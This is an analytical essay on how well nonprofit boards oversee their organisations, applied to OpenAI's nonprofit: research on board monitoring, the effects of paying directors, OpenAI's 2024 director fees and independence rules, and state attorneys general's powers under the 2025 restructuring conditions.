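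The Stanford team concluded that nonprofit directors' skills, resources and experience did not meet most organisations' needs. In Trust's *A deeper look at a new survey of nonprofit boards* (2015) objected that positive answers outweighed negative ones on the key questions. Both readings fit the numbers, because nearly a third of directors are dissatisfied with how their board evaluates performance and the rest are not. But satisfaction is weak evidence of good monitoring, since a satisfied director may not know what the board is missing. The lack of committees and targets supports the Stanford team's conclusion better than the directors' opinions do.

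BoardSource has run its own surveys, *Leading with Intent*, since 1994, and more than 800 organisations took part in the edition published in 2015. The most recent findings come from its 2024 dashboards, and BoardSource collected answers for the next edition until 31 August 2026, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026). The series is useful for tracking who sits on boards and what they do, but less so for judging whether their monitoring works, because the respondents are board chairs and chief executives who volunteer to take part and give their own view of effectiveness. In the 2017 edition, BoardSource described the data as a starting point for conversation and not necessarily a recommendation for practice.

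Survey answers also depend on whether the chief executive or a board member responds. *Revisiting Agency and Stewardship Theories* compared the answers of chief executives and board chairs at 474 nonprofits and found statistically significant differences in how they saw the board's performance, leadership and meetings. The study interprets this as support for agency theory, in which the two have different interests. A simpler explanation is that only the executive is there every day. Either way, it is risky to treat differences between the answers of Ostrower's executives and Stanford's directors as changes over time.

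### What statistical studies can show

*Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?* (Oster and O'Regan, 2005) uses survey data from New York City nonprofits to study the performance of individual directors. It offers some evidence that chief executives use their power to push directors towards raising money and away from monitoring. This would suit an executive, who would face fewer questions while the charity raised more money. But the executive may not be trying to avoid oversight. A charity that is short of cash may need donations more than monitoring, and its board would look the same in the data.

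Oster and O'Regan found no systematic link between directors' personal demographics and their performance, so good monitors are hard to identify from their biographies. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Building a Better Board* reports that in their data on 400 nonprofits, members of large boards were more likely to give money. Researchers who study corporate boards usually worry that directors on a large board will leave the work to each other, but one director's donation does not make another's less useful. This fundraising advantage may not extend to monitoring, because each of twenty directors can assume that someone else has read the safety report.

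Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2012), in *Nonprofit boards*, also reached a favourable conclusion about large boards. They reasoned that a charity with more programmes needs more directors, and found that charities with more programmes did tend to have larger boards. Charities with larger boards also tended to perform better overall and to tie managers' pay less closely to results. An earlier version of the paper (2006) used charities' Form 990 returns, so this evidence does not depend on executives' opinions of their boards.

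This is still a correlation. A charity that is already doing well may start more programmes, attract more prospective directors, and end up with a large board as a result. OpenAI's board shrank from nine to six in the months after ChatGPT launched. The study gives some reason to worry about this, but it cannot show that three more directors would have discovered more.

Money that a charity does not need is another possible sign of weak oversight. Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, examined charities with larger endowments than their circumstances seemed to justify. They tested three explanations:

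- **Growth.** The charity is saving for expansion, in which case its programmes or investments should later grow faster.
- **Good monitoring.** Donors trust the charity because somebody watches it closely, in which case more of its money should reach the cause.
- **Agency problems.** Managers like having a cushion and nobody makes them spend it, in which case spending on the cause should be low and pay high.

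The excess mostly persisted from year to year, and charities with a persistent excess did not grow faster. They spent less on programmes and paid their officers and directors more. Core and colleagues concluded that agency problems best explained the pattern.

In a later replication, Calabrese and Gupta (2019) also found no relation between persistent excess endowments and growth in programme spending. But they found that the same charities' fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, did grow, which the original study had not found. Some of the apparent hoarding may have been saving for a new building. Their results also changed when they altered the statistical model to fit the theory more closely. The 2006 finding is less certain than it first appeared, but it still suggests that rich charities can become slack.

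The most direct evidence on things going wrong concerns theft. US charities must disclose any significant theft or unauthorised use of assets (an "asset diversion") that they discover during the year. *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015; in print 2017) used these disclosures to study 1,528 charities from 2008 to 2012. It tested eleven measures of governance at once, which helps to separate the effect of an audit, for example, from the effects of other good habits that audited charities tend to have. Better governance in general was associated with a lower chance of a diversion, as were audits, managing in-house instead of contracting out, and monitoring by lenders and government funders.

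A charity can disclose only the thefts it discovers. Suppose two groups of 100 charities each have ten thefts. If the well-governed group discovers eight and the badly governed group four, good governance will appear to double the rate of theft. Harris and colleagues found less reported theft at well-governed charities despite this bias, so the true protective effect could be larger than their estimate. But honest, careful people may both set up good controls and steal less, in which case the controls would explain only part of the difference.

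Lenders and government funders can refuse to provide more money, which puts some of the pressure on charities that shareholders would otherwise apply. Their apparent influence therefore fits Fama and Jensen's theory. A board may monitor better when outsiders are also checking, though the study cannot show whether these funders improve the charities or choose ones that are already well run.

### Newer studies and the search for a causal test

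Recent work has focused on who sits on boards. *Board Capture in the Nonprofit Sector?* (2025) examines whether directors' lack of expertise helps executives dominate them. It measures capture by whether a chief executive keeps the job for a long time despite poor finances. This is reasonable for charities with tight budgets, but it would miss an executive who brings in a lot of money while neglecting the mission.

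Business people appointed to make up for a board's inexperience can serve outside interests, even if they have no job at the charity. Changhyun Ahn, Joel Houston and Sehoon Kim used tax returns, board data and lobbying disclosures to examine thousands of connections between companies and charities. Charities with corporate directors were significantly more likely to lobby for the political interests of those directors' companies, according to INFORMS's *New Study Reveals Corporate Directors on Charity Boards Drive Pro-Corporate Lobbying* (2025). Companies may place directors on the boards of charities that already agree with them, so the appointments may not have caused all of the lobbying.

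Wang and Elfenbein (2026), in *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, followed US nonprofits from 2010 to 2021 and matched those that newly appointed business executives with similar nonprofits. This takes better account of what each organisation was like before the appointment than comparing different charities at a single moment. But the organisations still chose whom to appoint and when. The study is also about acquiring and managing resources, and a board can get better at both without asking management harder questions.

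New York's Nonprofit Revitalization Act of 2013 barred officers from taking part in meetings where the board discussed or voted on their own pay. *Regulating CEO pay* (2021) uses the law to test whether chief executives had been influencing what boards paid them. Comparing pay before and after the law gives much stronger evidence of cause than comparing charities with different boards, because the law applied to boards regardless of how good they already were.

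This is the closest of these studies to an experiment, but it covers a narrow part of a board's work. Directors can see a proposed salary in full and compare it with salaries elsewhere, but they cannot check a chief executive's account of a safety review in the same way, even if the executive leaves the room. The broader case that nonprofit boards monitor weakly rests on theory, self-reports and correlations.

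### The case for committed directors

Fama and Jensen observed that charity directors are generally substantial donors who serve without pay. They argued that directors' willingness to keep giving money or time shows other donors that they take their task seriously, and did not conclude that boards without residual claimants must fail. Directors who serve unpaid because they care about a cause may oversee it more closely than directors who serve for a fee.

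They also thought that outside directors of companies had a reason besides fees to do well. Most were senior managers elsewhere, and a public failure on another company's board would damage their careers. The same can be true of a charity's directors if the board attracts enough attention. Concern for reputation can also make directors timid, since those who hope for further appointments may not want to be known for dismissing chief executives.

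Fama and Jensen inferred what works from which organisations survive, but nonprofits survive partly for other reasons. The economist Edward Glaeser pointed out that tax privileges are central to many of them. These privileges can sustain a charity for years despite a poor board. An unpaid donor's commitment is also no evidence of competence. A director may care deeply about AI safety but be unable to tell a thorough model evaluation from a superficial one.

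But OpenAI's history suggests that directors can be committed without a financial incentive. Its outside directors had nothing to gain financially in 2023, yet they challenged Altman more than once and finally dismissed him. Agency theory would not have predicted that much effort from them. A financial incentive addresses a lack of motivation, and these directors showed little sign of being unmotivated.

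An organisation's reporting and review procedures can also help committed amateurs oversee it. Fama and Jensen described how university trustees, who are mostly donors and not research experts, rely on reports from faculty senates and appointments committees and on reviews by outside academics. Deans and presidents generally serve fixed terms, with a formal evaluation at the end of each. Trustees can therefore learn that a department is in trouble without understanding its field.

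OpenAI's internal safety board was one element of such a system, but the directors depended on Altman for at least some of what they knew about its approvals. A university that let its president summarise all the faculty's reports would have the same problem. Sending a safety board's decisions straight to the outside directors would take little effort and would help unpaid directors as much as paid ones.

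*Boards as an Accountability Mechanism*, which uses Ostrower's survey, found good reason for concern about boards' performance but noted that nobody had proposed a better alternative.

### From small charities to a giant company

Nearly 85% of the charities in Ostrower's survey spent less than $2 million a year, and fewer than 800 were larger. *Board Study Slanted Too Much Toward Smaller Charities* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007) reported that Dan Prives, a nonprofit finance expert, therefore warned against reading too much into the survey. His criticism is a little unfair to a national survey, because most charities are small and a representative sample has to reflect that. But it is a serious objection to applying the survey's averages to a board that oversees one of the world's largest AI companies.

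Judged by its own staff and budget, the OpenAI nonprofit of 2023 was a small charity with a small charity's board, fairly similar to those in this sample. It differed in the business it controlled, and none of these surveys or statistical studies was designed to examine a board in that position.

Some of the weaknesses the surveys found are easy for a rich organisation to correct. A company of OpenAI's size can afford auditors, lawyers and board committees, and its directors need not track its finances through monthly bank statements. Pressure on directors to raise donations also matters less when investors and customers supply the money. If the surveys' results mainly reflect a lack of resources, an AI company's board has better prospects than those results suggest.

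The problems described by Miller and by Fama and Jensen are harder to solve with money. Fama and Jensen called an organisation complex when the knowledge needed for its decisions is spread among many people and is hard to pass on. An AI developer is an extreme example, because its engineers learn how a model behaves from thousands of tests and the board sees a few pages about them. Progress towards the mission is also even harder to measure than in an ordinary charity. A food bank can count meals, but there is no agreed measure of whether AGI is on course to benefit all of humanity.

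The statistical studies measure success in ways that suit charities better than AI companies. Harris and colleagues studied theft, which leaves money missing from the accounts. Core and colleagues studied spending and pay. An AI company could have clean audits, modest salaries and fast growth, and still release a dangerous model. Good results on these measures would therefore reassure the nonprofit's directors only about the part of their job that most resembles an ordinary board's.

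A company under nonprofit control also faces some discipline that a charity lacks, but that discipline serves a purpose other than the nonprofit's mission. Investors price its shares on expected profit whenever it raises money, and they can refuse to invest again. Fama and Jensen described withdrawals by mutual fund investors as a form of partial takeover that can discipline the fund's managers. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had a similar power in November 2023, and it helped the dismissed chief executive.

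The comparison with small charities is too optimistic in one important respect. While a passive charity board mostly leaves managers free to do as they like, a passive board over an AI company leaves them exposed to pressure from investors, employees and competitors, who may all push in the same direction. The AI company's directors therefore have to do more than the average charity board just to keep the mission from being weakened, and they have no share price, takeover bids or ow ​ner lawsuits to show them when they are failing.

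## Does paying directors improve their oversight?

Agency theory suggests an obvious remedy for directors who gain nothing from monitoring, which is to pay them. The companies under the OpenAI nonprofit did so in 2024, when they paid fees to its outside directors, who had served for nothing the year before. A fee can change a board in four ways:

- **Effort.** Directors may put in more work if they get something for it.
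- **Recruitment.** People who cannot afford to give their time away can join the board.
- **Motivation.** Money may displace the sense of duty that made a volunteer take on the work.
- **Dependence.** Directors who value the fee have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever can end it.

Paying directors could improve oversight by increasing their effort and widening recruitment, but it could also weaken oversight by reducing goodwill and making directors dependent on the pay. Researchers have measured effort fairly well, at least as attendance. Dependence is much harder to study because nobody records the objections directors decide not to raise.

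### What a meeting fee buys

The best evidence on whether pay affects directors' effort comes from business. *Do directors perform for pay?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2008) studied directors' attendance at listed companies from 1996 to 2003. Many of these companies paid outside directors for each board meeting they attended, about $1,000 on average. Directors were less likely to have attendance problems where the fee was higher, which is surprising because $1,000 is a small part of a typical director's wealth. Adams and Ferreira found the same pattern in two data sets that did not overlap in an earlier version of the paper (2005), so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample.

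Adams and Ferreira (2008) also studied banks, whose regulators strongly urge directors to attend board meetings, in *Regulatory Pressure and Bank Directors' Incentives to Attend Board Meetings*. They used the annual statements in which companies must name directors who missed too many meetings. Bank directors appeared to attend less reliably than directors of nonfinancial companies despite the regulatory pressure, and their attendance varied with their incentives. Directors with poor attendance were no more likely to leave the board. Telling directors to be diligent may achieve little if those who aren't face no consequences, which is roughly the position of most charity directors.

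These studies are correlational, and companies that pay higher fees may run their boards better in other ways. Attendance is also an incomplete measure of oversight, because a director can attend every meeting without reading the papers or asking a question. WilmerHale faulted OpenAI's 2023 directors for a rushed and incomplete inquiry, which a meeting fee would not have corrected.

Most listed companies no longer pay directors by the meeting. Dunshee (2019), in *Director Meeting Fees. . .Going, Going, Gone?*, cites a report by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer that fewer than 25% of public companies still did, although most private companies did. The usual alternative is a flat annual retainer. Directors on a retainer earn nothing extra for attending another meeting, so the findings on meeting fees do not directly apply to retainers.

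Pearl Meyer advised companies whose directors still want attendance pay to check whether the retainer reflects an unusually heavy workload, and to consider an additional one-off retainer for exceptional events. An AI developer could pay such a retainer when it asks directors to investigate a serious security breach. This would tie some of their pay to work done without giving them a reason to hold more meetings.

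### When a small payment is worse than none

*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tests what happens when people who would have worked for nothing receive a little money. In one experiment, 180 Israeli school pupils worked in pairs, collecting for charity door to door. One group of pairs received no reward. The researchers promised a second group 1% of what it collected and a third group 10%, paid from their own funds so that the charities lost nothing. The unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average, the pairs promised 1% collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219.

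In a second experiment, 160 university students answered 50 quiz questions for a fixed participation fee. Those who received no bonus got about 28 right on average. A bonus of a tenth of a shekel per correct answer reduced the average to 23, while a bonus of one shekel raised it to nearly 35. Raising the bonus to three shekels made no further difference.

A plausible explanation is that a tiny reward makes people see a favour as a badly paid job. This need not conflict with the results on meeting fees. Company directors mostly receive a retainer as well, so they already think of the role as paid work, and an extra $1,000 doesn't change that.

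These results come from school pupils and quiz-takers, so they are only suggestive for the board of an AI company. They count most clearly against token fees, such as a few hundred dollars a year for a charity director who would have served anyway. A fee of more than $100,000 is not a token, and the quiz results suggest that pay on that scale can increase effort. But the pupils paid 10% still collected slightly less than the unpaid ones. If volunteers already care a great deal about the cause, as OpenAI's outside directors seemed to in 2023, even a substantial fee may add little to their effort.

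### How paid nonprofit boards behave

In Ostrower's national survey, 2% of US charities paid directors for board service, as did 10% of those that spent more than $40 million a year. She found little support for the idea that pay makes boards more active. This is weak evidence against paying directors, because a charity with a passive board may introduce fees to make it more active, and the board's existing passivity would then look like an effect of the fees.

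Pay is much more common at grant-making foundations, which usually live off an endowment and do not have to explain their costs to donors. *Foundation Trustee Fees* (2003), by Christine Ahn, Pablo Eisenberg and Channapha Khamvongsa, examined the tax returns of 238 foundations. Most of them paid their trustees, and the fees totaled nearly $45 million in 1998. The report is openly critical and highlights cases of abuse, so it cannot show how often paid trustees do a good job. It is mainly relevant to the question of who limits the fees. Trustees who control an endowment and choose their own successors can pay themselves generously without approval from anyone outside the board.

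Credit unions, which are nonprofit cooperatives that take deposits and make loans, could provide a better test. US law lets a federal credit union pay only one board officer for serving, but some states let the credit unions they charter pay more board members. If a state lifted a ban on paying directors, researchers could compare loan losses and examiners' ratings before and after the change with those in states that kept their bans. Even a convincing result might not apply to the OpenAI nonprofit, because its directors elect one another, while a credit union's members elect its directors and can vote them out.

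The argument that paying directors widens recruitment depends less on surveys. A researcher earning $150,000 a year who dropped to a four-day week to serve on an unpaid board would lose $30,000 a year, which many people cannot afford. A fee of $30,000 would make up the loss. A larger fee may still be justified by the responsibility or the risk of a lawsuit, but it isn't needed to make the seat affordable, and it gives the director more to lose.

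### What the law changes when a director accepts a fee

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields a charity's volunteers, including its directors, from personal liability for ordinary carelessness in their work. It does not cover gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing, and it does not stop the charity from suing them. A director counts as a volunteer only if they receive no compensation for the job beyond expenses, and no more than $500 a year in benefits given in place of pay. The definition is not limited to compensation from the charity, so OpenAI's outside directors could hardly rely on the Act's protection after accepting large fees from related companies.

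Losing this protection may deter a director of a small charity who owns a house and has no insurance. It matters less at a large company, which can insure its directors and promise to cover their legal costs. The risk of lawsuits could slightly improve oversight by making paid directors more careful, but it can also make a board concentrate on paperwork.

California limits paid insiders to 49% of a charity's board, but directors don't count as paid insiders just because they receive reasonable fees for board service. The limit applies only to charities incorporated in California, so it doesn't cover the OpenAI nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation.

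The main legal limit on directors' pay is a federal rule that it must be reasonable for the work. If a director's services are worth $100,000 and the fee is $140,000, the $40,000 difference is an excess benefit, and the director owes a 25% tax on it, or $10,000. The director must also return the excess, and owes a further 200% tax, or $80,000, if they don't return it in time. The rule also covers pay from a company that the charity controls.

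A charity's pay is presumed reasonable if people with no stake in the decision approve it, rely on data about comparable jobs and record their reasons at the time. This procedure is hard to follow for directors' own fees, because if every outside director receives the same fee, they all have a stake in the decision, and the only other board members may be executives they are supposed to monitor. The charity can still defend the fee as reasonable, but without the presumption it will have more to prove.

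The OpenAI nonprofit is a public charity, so it is not subject to the stricter rules for private foundations, the legal category for most endowed grant-makers. Tax law forbids most dealings between a private foundation and its insiders, apart from reasonable pay for necessary services. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity after its 2025 restructuring, which some commentators thought had made it a private foundation.

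### What OpenAI's outside directors earned in 2024

OpenAI's Form 990 for 2024 lists eight outside directors. It reports that each worked an average of five hours a week for the charity, without pay from it, and no hours for related organisations. Related organisations nevertheless paid all eight.

| Outside director | Background | Pay from related organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | $143,702 |
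| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | $140,000 |
| Susan Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | $140,000 |
| Bret Taylor | Board chair and technology executive | $140,000 |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | $127,500 |
| Fidji Simo | Then chief executive of Instacart | $127,500 |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | $99,030 |
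| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | $53,494 |

Nakasone joined in June and Kolter in August, which probably explains their lower figures. The three identical payments of $140,000 look more like an annual retainer than fees for individual meetings. For five hours of work a week, or 260 hours a year, $140,000 is about $538 an hour. If a director worked 15 hours a week, the rate would be about $179.

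D'Angelo is the only outside director who served throughout both 2023 and 2024. His listed hours rose from three a week to five as his pay rose from nothing to $140,000. If the fee caused the whole increase, the 104 extra hours cost about $1,350 each. But the board also had more work in 2024. It had to oversee the rest of the WilmerHale review, and in May it created a safety committee that spent 90 days preparing recommendations. The listed hours for both years are too rough to separate the effect of the pay from that of the extra work.

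The fees did not noticeably open the board to people of modest means. Most of the directors had held very senior positions and could probably have afforded to serve unpaid. A fee may still have helped persuade busy people to take a demanding and exposed position, but the return cannot show who would have declined without one.

Related companies paid the charity's eight outside directors a total of $971,226. That was nearly six times the $164,975 that the charity spent that year apart from its grants. The charity had one employee and spent nothing on legal fees. If a full-time analyst costs $300,000 a year, the directors' fees would pay for three, who would work a total of about 6,000 hours a year. Eight directors working five hours a week would work about 2,080. Analysts can't replace directors because they can't vote to stop a model's release, but they can do most of the reading and checking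 that a good vote requires.

These figures predate the October 2025 restructuring. December 2026 reports on the nonprofit's 2025 return focus on the value of its stake in the company. Neither Slashdot's extract from the New York Times nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives figures for directors' pay or personal shareholdings, so the fees may have changed since 2024.

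### Why the return counts them as independent

The 2024 return counts eight of the nine voting directors as independent, evidently everyone except Altman. This is compatible with six-figure fees because of how the IRS defines the word. Its instructions for Form 990 treat directors as independent if they meet three conditions:

- The charity and its related organisations do not employ them.
- They do not receive more than $10,000 a year from those organisations as contractors. Reasonable pay for serving on the board does not count towards this limit.
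- They and their relatives have no dealings with the organisations of the kinds that the return must disclose, such as loans and certain business transactions.

A director can therefore earn $140,000 from the board seat and still count as independent, but a $15,000 fee for a consulting project would disqualify them. This distinction makes some sense because a consultant has to please the managers who award the next project, whereas a board may set equal fees for all directors that do not depend on managers' approval. The definition also applies the same test to every charity, which makes returns easier to compare.

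But it shows little about whether a particular director could afford to lose the seat. It also misses benefits to a director's employer. In 2024 the nonprofit gave research grants of $950,000 to Carnegie Mellon, where Kolter works, and $518,000 to Harvard, where Summers was a professor. Nothing in the return connects either man with the grants, and a charity that funds AI research would find it hard to avoid both universities. Still, a cautious reader would want to know about such ties, and a count of independent directors leaves them out.

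Shares in the company would tie directors to it more strongly than a flat fee. According to the return, three people on its list of directors, officers and other highly paid or former staff took part in a related organisation's equity plan. They held "profits interests", which have no value if the company is liquidated on the day it grants them and generally vest only if the holder continues to serve. The return does not name the three. It gives detailed pay figures for Chris Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, but these figures were required because of their total pay or their status as former directors, so they are not necessarily the three who took part in the plan.

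A profits interest would be a poor way to pay a director who oversees the company. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion when it grants a director a profits interest of 0.001%. The interest is worth nothing if the company stays at that value and $1 million if the company's value doubles. The director would gain from a quick launch that raises the company's value and might lose from a delay, whereas a flat fee would not depend on the launch date.

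### What a dissenting director stands to lose

Even a flat fee stops when a director leaves the board. Suppose a director on $140,000 a year expects to serve for another three years and is considering whether to vote against a model release that the chief executive wants. The director thinks there is a 30% chance that this vote will cost the seat. The probability is invented, but with it the calculation is simple:

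0.30 × 3 × $140,000 = $126,000

The expected cost of dissent is $126,000, ignoring tax and the value of the freed time. With a fee of $30,000 it would be $27,000, and with no fee it would be zero. The same sum may be most of a year's salary for an academic but hardly noticeable to a founder with hundreds of millions of dollars, so a board that uses pay to recruit less wealthy directors also recruits people who depend more on the pay.

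The research on meeting fees makes this harder to dismiss, because if about $1,000 affects whether wealthy directors turn up, $126,000 might affect how they vote. However, few directors have a strong moral reason to skip a meeting, so a small fee is enough to get them to attend. A director voting on a model they believe is dangerous has much more at stake than their pay, including a reputation that would suffer if the model did serious harm.

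There is also some evidence that paid directors at OpenAI have been willing to object. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. If so, the chance of losing a seat over such a request was probably far below 30%. But both delays were short and management accepted them, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the committee blocked the company's most important product for a year.

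Directors often have larger ties to the company than their fees. Not For Private Gain points out that the two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Good relations with a major supplier may be worth much more to such a director than $140,000 a year, so refusing the fee would still leave the larger conflict.

### Who should pay an overseer?

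An overseer should not depend for income on the organisation it reviews. Auditors are a familiar example, since the companies whose accounts they check also pay them. On this reasoning, the nonprofit itself should pay its directors. This matters most for directors who, like Kolter, sit only on the nonprofit's board, because their value lies in being separate from the company.

In 2024 the nonprofit would have struggled to pay the directors itself. Eight annual fees of $140,000 would have totalled $1.12 million, more than its income of $691,271 that year, although it could have covered them for a while from its $14 million in net assets. By 2025 it was giving away about $41 million a year, and the same fees would have equalled less than 3% of its grants, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave payment to the company.

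One objection is that the charity controls the company, so its directors ultimately control the money whichever account it comes from. This has some merit, because a director depends on whoever can stop the payments, and at OpenAI that is largely the other directors, who elect the board. A director who dissents alone can lose the seat, and the fee with it, if the rest of the board sides with the chief executive. The $126,000 in the example would also be the same if the charity paid it.

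Changing who pays the nonprofit's directors would help more if the nonprofit and the company had different board members. The company's directors could not then threaten the income of the people overseeing them, and the nonprofit's directors would have a clearer idea of whom they work for. As long as the boards overlap almost completely, the terms of the fee matter more than who pays it.

The nonprofit could address this problem by appointing a director for three years and guaranteeing the full $420,000, even if the board removed that director early for anything other than misconduct or persistent neglect. The director would then expect to lose almost no money by dissenting during the term, though hopes of reappointment could still encourage caution near its end. Making the term non-renewable would remove that concern, but the board would lose experienced directors.

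However, guaranteed pay also protects a lazy director. Pay can encourage effort only if it depends on the work, but any condition gives somebody the power to judge whether the director has met it. The safest conditions, such as attending meetings and completing assigned reviews, leave little room for judgement. It is easy to justify withholding money from a director who missed half of the safety committee's meetings, but withholding it because a director was "unconstructive" would invite the pressure that the guarantee was meant to prevent.

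Paying directors from the charity's own funds also creates the risk that Ahn, Eisenberg and Khamvongsa described at foundations. If the OpenAI nonprofit's directors set their own fees, they would depend less on the company but could more easily overpay themselves. An outside panel could set the fees and publish its reasons, which would also help with the legal problem that no director is disinterested in the decision. OpenAI explained in its 2024 return how Altman's and the treasurer's pay was decided, but not who set the outside directors' fees or how.

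## Can attorneys general make up for a weak board?

If the OpenAI nonprofit's directors neglect its purpose, no shareholder can vote them out. Someone has to sue them instead, and US law gives very few people the right to do so.

### Who may sue a charity's directors

The attorney general can sue directors who break their fiduciary duties, and a fellow director usually can too. Some charities have voting members who can sue. A person with a specific legal interest sometimes can as well, such as a donor whose contract allows them to reclaim a misused gift. Ordinary donors generally cannot sue, because they have given the money away. Members of the public usually cannot either, because the charity's benefits are spread over so many people that no individual has a distinct claim.

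There is a decent argument for restricting standing, the right to bring a case. Lawsuits cost a charity money even when it wins, and without restrictions anyone who disliked its decisions could tie it up in court. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, so if beneficiaries could sue, anyone could. But if the attorney general does nothing, there may be nobody else to bring a case. A director who sues colleagues may have to pay for a lawyer and can lose their seat at the next election.

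Everyone else can only ask the attorney general to act. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* argued that he could make OpenAI transfer billions of dollars to other nonprofits. Five weeks later, OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions". ArcaMax reported that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, in another letter, alleged self-dealing because Altman, D'Angelo, Brockman and Sutskever held shares in Cerebras, a company that does business with OpenAI. Bonta could choose whether to investigate such complaints.

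An attorney general who does act has strong powers. The office can demand records and testimony. It can ask a court to block a transaction, remove directors, make them repay losses or, in an extreme case, close the charity and give its assets to another. California's attorney general can oversee OpenAI even though it is chartered in Delaware, because California's supervision law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there.

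### Why careless directors rarely lose

Under the business judgment rule, courts generally presume that directors acted in good faith, without a conflict of interest and with a reasonable amount of information. Many courts apply the rule to charities as well as companies. A judge who would have decided differently will still leave the decision alone unless the attorney general proves something worse than a mistake, such as disloyalty, bad faith or gross negligence.

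If OpenAI's safety committee approved a model that later caused serious harm, its members would probably win in court if they had read the test results, questioned the engineers and recorded their reasons. The attorney general would have a case if they had received 300 pages the night before and approved the model in a 20-minute call. Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) after they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting with almost no documents. Delaware soon changed its law to let corporate charters free directors from paying damages for carelessness. A court can still order careless directors to act, but they risk much less of their own money.

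Failure to monitor is even harder to prove. Under the Delaware case *Caremark* (1996), directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for overseeing food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee to oversee safety. Even an understaffed committee that oversees safety poorly may be enough to defeat a claim that the board did nothing.

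An attorney general has a better chance of challenging a decision when directors have a conflict of interest. Under Delaware law, a director who serves on two boards owes full loyalty to both organizations, so directors of both the nonprofit and the company cannot count on the courts' usual deference when the interests of the two diverge. But the attorney general would still have to learn about the decision.

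### How many people do the enforcing

The main national count of state charity regulators, in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), found the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff across all the offices surveyed. Nearly a third of jurisdictions had less than one full-time person, about half had between one and ten, and around a fifth had ten or more. The United States then had roughly a million public charities, or nearly 3,000 for each staff member.

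The count is ten years old, and it understates what a large state can do in an important case, where the attorney general can bring in consumer protection lawyers and hire outside experts. California's November 2026 complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Bonta on its front page, more than many states had to oversee all their charities. The count matters more for routine monitoring, because a small office can read an annual return and follow up complaints but can't keep track of what each board asks its managers.

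There is some evidence that the rules themselves affect charities. In *Constraining Managers without Owners*, Desai and Yetman (2015) built indices of how strictly states regulate nonprofits and compared them with the nonprofits' behaviour. Nonprofits in stricter states tended to spend more on charity and to be more active when the economy did badly. Those states may differ in other ways, including the kinds of charity they attract, so the rules may not have caused all of this. And a charity that controls an AI company could spend generously on good causes while giving the company little attention.

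### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

OpenAI's decision to restructure gave both states an unusual chance to impose conditions. Under its December 2024 plan, the company would have run itself while the nonprofit paid for work in health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened her review two months earlier. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser, and worked with Bonta's office. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

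California set out its conditions in a signed memorandum dated 27 October 2025. Delaware set out largely parallel conditions in a Statement of No Objection issued the next day.

The most important condition limits what the company's directors may consider. Not For Private Gain (2025) warned in May that a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance profit against its mission would undermine the nonprofit's power to appoint directors. The nonprofit could dismiss a director who put profit first, but the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. Clause 8 of California's memorandum addresses this problem for safety and security issues, on which the directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

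The clause's effect depends largely on which decisions count as safety issues. Suppose the company wants to release a model two weeks early because a competitor is about to launch. The directors must ignore the revenue if this is a safety decision, but they can consider it if this is a question of commercial timing. The clause expressly covers everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides, which helps, but Not For Private Gain criticized it for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

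It is also unclear who would enforce the clause. An attorney general's charity powers cover the nonprofit's directors but do not extend directly to the company's board. Under Delaware law, only significant shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's mission, and Not For Private Gain stated in May 2025 that it had no known reported cases of one doing so. The nonprofit held 26% of OpenAI Group at closing, which makes it a significant shareholder that could sue. If it did not, an attorney general could ask its directors why. But most of those directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing themselves.

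The SSC must remain a committee of the nonprofit. Under clause 9, a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions in developing and deploying models, consistent with practice before the restructuring. The attorney general must receive the contract and any material amendments. The public can't easily tell how far the right extends, because OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's earlier powers.

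The memorandum sets no minimum staff or budget for the SSC. Instead, it relies on the company's general duty under clause 13 to lend people and technology to the nonprofit. This could give the SSC plenty of help, but the people on loan would still be employees of the company they were checking. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company even signed the memorandum for the nonprofit, a sign that the nonprofit is short of independent staff.

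Other clauses deal with board membership, information and enforcement:

| Clause | What California's memorandum requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Advance notice to the attorney general of material changes to the SSC's authority | How much notice |
| 14 | Within a year, one existing nonprofit director besides the SSC's chair serves only on the nonprofit's board | Every other director may serve on both boards |
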